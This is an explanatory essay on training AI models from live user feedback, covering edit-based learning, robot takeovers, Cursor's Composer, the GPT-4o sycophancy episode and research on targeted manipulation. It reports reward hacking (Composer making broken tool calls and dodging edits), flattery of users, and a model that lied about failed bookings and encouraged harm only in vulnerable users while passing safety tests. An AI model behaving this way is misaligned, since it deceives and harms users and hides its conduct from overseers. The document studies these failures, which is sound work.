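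SDPO can also update a model after each reply from one person, which comes close to live shaping. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this only with simulated users. For one who preferred short, casual summaries for beginners, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200. When the researchers reversed a user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. But the same AI model simulated the user and judged the summaries, and it responded far more consistently than real users, who often give vague feedback or none.

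### Learning from edits

People who use a writing assistant often fix its draft instead of explaining what was wrong. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) show in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that a single edit can teach a model in three ways. For example, a user might change an assistant's draft from "Hey, we're running late" to "Dear Ms. Ortiz, the project is two weeks late."

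- As target text, the edit teaches the model to write the user's version. This works badly if the user fixed only the worst part.
- As a comparison, it teaches the model to prefer the user's version to its own, for example with DPO. The edited text then only has to be better, not ideal.
- As a cost, it teaches the model to avoid drafts that need many changes. The developer trains a second model to predict the amount of editing, then uses reinforcement learning to reduce it.

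Which works best depends on the users and the data, so Misra and colleagues train several policies and let software choose among them during use. For each new request, it picks the policy with the lowest value of

C/N − α√(log t / N)

where C is the total editing the policy has caused, N the number of times the software has used it, t the number of requests so far, and α how strongly to favor less-tested policies. Say that at the 100th email, one policy has averaged 12 edits over 60 emails and another 13 edits over 10. With α at 5, their values are 10.6 and 9.6, so the software tries the second policy again despite its worse average.

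This combination outperformed methods that used only one kind of feedback, though the users were again simulated. It also scores an unedited draft as perfect, even if the draft contains a serious error and a real user sent it without reading it.

### Deciding how far a correction should reach

A single reply can contain a correction that everyone would want, a personal preference and an unrelated request. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, separate them before training. Their system, SLIFT, asks whether an answer could fully satisfy the original request without the change:

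- If it couldn't, the change is a "Fix", such as correcting a factual error. The model learns it as default behavior, using a version of SDPO.
- If it could, the change is a "Spec", such as explaining something with a kitchen analogy. A separate component learns when this kind of refinement would help and otherwise leaves the answer alone.
- If the message gives no reliable direction for improving the answer, it is "Null" and adds nothing to the training.

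This is a sensible way to keep one user's taste out of everyone else's answers. But the original model sorts the corrections, so its knowledge limits which ones are kept. If a tax accountant corrects an error that the model doesn't recognize, the model may discard the correction as conflicting with the task, even though expert corrections are most valuable in such cases.

Developers can also store corrections without retraining the model. *LiveAsset* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saves each correction as a requirement that software can check, along with an explanation of when it applies and any relevant facts. In the paper's example, an agent writing a product review claims that a hair styler saves the user ten minutes, and the user objects because they have never timed it. In later reviews, the system checks for unsupported personal claims and has the agent replace them with a placeholder.

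The system compares the results before and after a correction because people often don't say what they want instead. Of 331 corrective or clarifying messages in real coding sessions, 135 identified a problem without stating the desired result.

Liu and colleagues tested the system with simulated users on five sets of tasks. On repeated research and reporting tasks, an agent using GPT-6 Luna met 92.5% of the learned requirements, weighted by importance, when it had them stored. It met 80.1% when it had only the full record of earlier conversations, and 21.8% when it had neither. The advantage of stored requirements over the full record was less reliable on new tasks. On one set of changed tasks, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 0.957 with the full record and 0.866 with the stored requirements.

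The checks happen after the agent has used its tools but before the user sees its reply, so they can fix a false claim in a draft but can't stop the agent from sending an email.

### Robot takeovers as training data

A person correcting a robot can also take control of it. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained robots at the company Physical Intelligence to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. During some attempts, an expert watched and took over by remote control when the robot made a mistake.

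A second model estimated how many steps remained until the robot would succeed. The method then labeled each of the robot's actions "positive" or "negative", depending on whether it improved enough on that estimate, and labeled every human correction "positive". The policy learned which actions went with each label, so engineers could later ask it for positive ones. On the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The policy also learned from attempts without human help, so these figures don't show how much the corrections contributed.

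Labeling every correction "positive" assumes that the expert is right. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that taking over disrupts the task and that even experts' takeovers vary in quality. The problem is worse with humanoid robots, which are hard to control remotely. *ROVE* (2026) reports that treating takeovers as expert demonstrations can teach a robot a person's hesitations and mistakes. *BEE* (2026) deals with this by predicting which parts of a correction people make consistently. The robot stays close to the correction in those parts and has more freedom in the rest.

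*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several approaches on 16 two-armed robots doing eight tasks, from restocking groceries to brewing tea. The robots practiced for four hours, with people taking over when necessary, and produced about 60 robot-hours of data. The robots received a new version of the shared policy every 50 training steps.

| Training | Average score, all tasks | Score for brewing tea |
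|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations only | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| HG-DAgger, which imitates corrections | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Reinforcement learning from attempts and takeovers | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Training the robots to imitate corrections helped overall but made them slightly worse at making tea. Wang and colleagues think this may be because people corrected the robots inconsistently. Their own method also learned from failed attempts and from whether each attempt eventually succeeded.

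Robots may not need corrections to become more skilled. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 96 robots that improved from the outcomes of their own attempts, without further demonstrations or corrective actions. If so, the case for keeping a person to supervise depends on how much harm they prevent. Takeover data is a poor guide to that, because *Q-OIL* (2026) found that people step in when a robot's progress stalls. A robot that makes steady progress while scratching the table might not prompt anyone to intervene.

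### Retraining on live traffic

The company behind the coding tool Cursor has described in unusual detail how it trains models on its users' behavior. It started with Tab, which suggests the next piece of code as someone types. According to RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), Tab learned from which suggestions users accepted or rejected and handled over 400 million requests a day.

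Cursor then applied the approach to its coding agent, Composer. Jackson and colleagues report that users usually react within an hour of a suggested edit. In each five-hour training cycle, Cursor converts billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates the model, and tests it for significant regressions before release. A user's reaction can therefore affect a new version on the same day.

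In a test on real users, 2.28% more of the agent's edits stayed in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Both are reasonable signs of a more useful agent, but an edit with a hidden security flaw also stays in the code until someone notices the flaw.

Composer also found ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the agent called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Without intervention, it would have made fewer and fewer edits.

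Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in real use, because people trying to get work done will object. That is true of tricks that users dislike, although Cursor's monitoring, rather than user objections, caught the excessive questions. Tricks that users enjoy are much harder to catch through their objections.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

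OpenAI already trained the model on several rewards, and believes the update weakened the influence of the main one, which had limited sycophancy. Changing how much each reward counts can reverse the model's behavior, even if the rewards themselves stay the same. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1 point and a flattering one 0.4, while user ratings give them 0.3 and 0.8. The honest answer scores higher (0.86 to 0.48) if ratings count for 20% of the total, but the flattering one scores higher (0.64 to 0.58) if they count for 60%.

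The ratings may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI thought that changes that had each looked beneficial on their own might have caused the problem in combination. It called this an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

OpenAI's automated tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

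A few people had noticed something wrong, but a larger number of favorable ratings outweighed their concerns. OpenAI has since said it will let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when user tests look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also says it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone who asks whether to quit their job can rate an encouraging answer within seconds, but may not learn for months whether it was good advice.

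Human judgments don't always favor flattery, though. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared how strongly answers agreed with the user in three sets of human judgments. In Anthropic's early chat data, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%. In a more recent dataset from five countries, the two figures were almost equal. Agreement was also often appropriate because the user was right.

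The differences were larger when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on pairs of answers, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost, by 23.4 percentage points. In the five-country dataset, it lost slightly more often than it won. The two datasets differed in their questions and models as well as their judges, but the result suggests that developers shouldn't assume training on users' votes has the same effect as training on paid labelers' choices.

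### Learning which users to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested how far training on ratings could go wrong. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book tickets but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see the tool's output, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

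In another setting, simulated users sought therapy-like advice, and only 2% of them rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behavior such as drug use. The model learned to encourage such behavior in those users and gave the others appropriate advice.

Targeting vulnerable users earns the model more reward because it can identify them from what they say. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and give +1 when the model encourages harm and −1 when it gives good advice, while everyone else does the reverse. Always giving good advice earns an average of 0.96, always encouraging harm earns −0.96, and treating each group differently earns 1. Targeting raises the average by only 0.04 over always giving good advice, so it would be hard to detect from the total reward. A developer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

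Williams and colleagues also found that standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change. They simulated the users and deliberately made some easy to exploit, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in commercial products. But it does show that a model's good treatment of most users is weak evidence of how it treats the rest.

Paid labelers are partly protected from manipulation. A model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that labelers share. Williams and colleagues note that this protection weakens when labelers chat with the model themselves, as Anthropic's workers did. Separating labelers from the model being trained kept them from seeing their effect on it, but also made them harder to manipulate individually.

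### Consent and shared models

A labeler knows that their judgments will train a model, but a user who writes "that's the wrong client" may only be trying to finish an invoice. The message could contain confidential details, and the user may not want a competitor to benefit from the correction. Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency, consent and governance in the use of such data. Asking permission doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model then learns only from people who agree, and their needs may differ from everyone else's.

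Users haven't agreed to be affected by one another's corrections either. Cobot had a separate policy for each user, but most models trained on live traffic have one policy for everyone. One complaint among millions about a common task will have little influence, but a complaint about a rare type of tax claim may be the only correction the developer has for it. If that correction is wrong, the error could reach the few users who depend on the answer, and hardly anyone else could spot it.

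Some users may also mislead the model on purpose. SDPO can't by itself distinguish an honest correction from an attempt to make the model unsafe. Such users could repeatedly reward behavior the developer has forbidden, and the resulting change might appear only in conversations like theirs.

### Delays, filters and separate memories

Waiting longer before training would give people time to discover whether an answer helped, and give staff time to examine a new version. OpenAI needed about two days to recognize the problem with GPT-4o, and a developer that released a version every five hours could release nine more in that time. But feedback that arrives a month later is about an old model. Developers therefore have to choose between judgments of current behavior and later judgments by people who know how things turned out. For advice about health, money or relationships, the later judgments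 are probably more useful.

Filters are less dependable. Williams and colleagues had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about successful bookings and began talking users out of booking at all. They also mixed in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce harmful advice but improved scores on the standard tests, so a developer could have mistaken the model for a safer one.

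Keeping corrections in a separate memory for each user prevents one person's preferences from changing everyone's model, but it can make sycophancy worse for that person. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. A list of specific requirements, like the one LiveAsset keeps, might avoid this problem because it doesn't describe the user's opinions, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't test such lists.

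The safest arrangement would be to keep corrections with the user who made them, in a form they can read and delete. A developer could then ask permission to use particular corrections more widely, and have someone who knows the subject check them before using them. Thumbs-down ratings would still help the developer find answers that need checking, even if they weren't used directly as a reward signal.

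### What these methods give back to overseers

Robot takeovers restore the most of what oversight lost. The operator judges the current policy, or one very close to it, can override it immediately, and may see an improved version within the same session. In a fleet of 16 robots, however, an operator can't easily tell whether their own correction caused the improvement.

Training on written replies mainly restores people's control over what feedback they give and when they give it. Composer's rapid updates also mean that users are judging the current model's behavior, while SDPO's main experiment used old conversations with other models. Neither method gives users a new way to stop the system. Storing users' requirements lets them see whether a correction lasted, at least when they repeat a similar task, but it doesn't change the underlying policy.

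Most users whose corrections help retrain a shared model still don't see the effect. They may use the new version the next morning without knowing that it has changed or that their complaint contributed, so they have no particular reason to check whether the developer understood it. Developers could offer willing users the same before-and-after comparison suggested earlier for the tax accountant.
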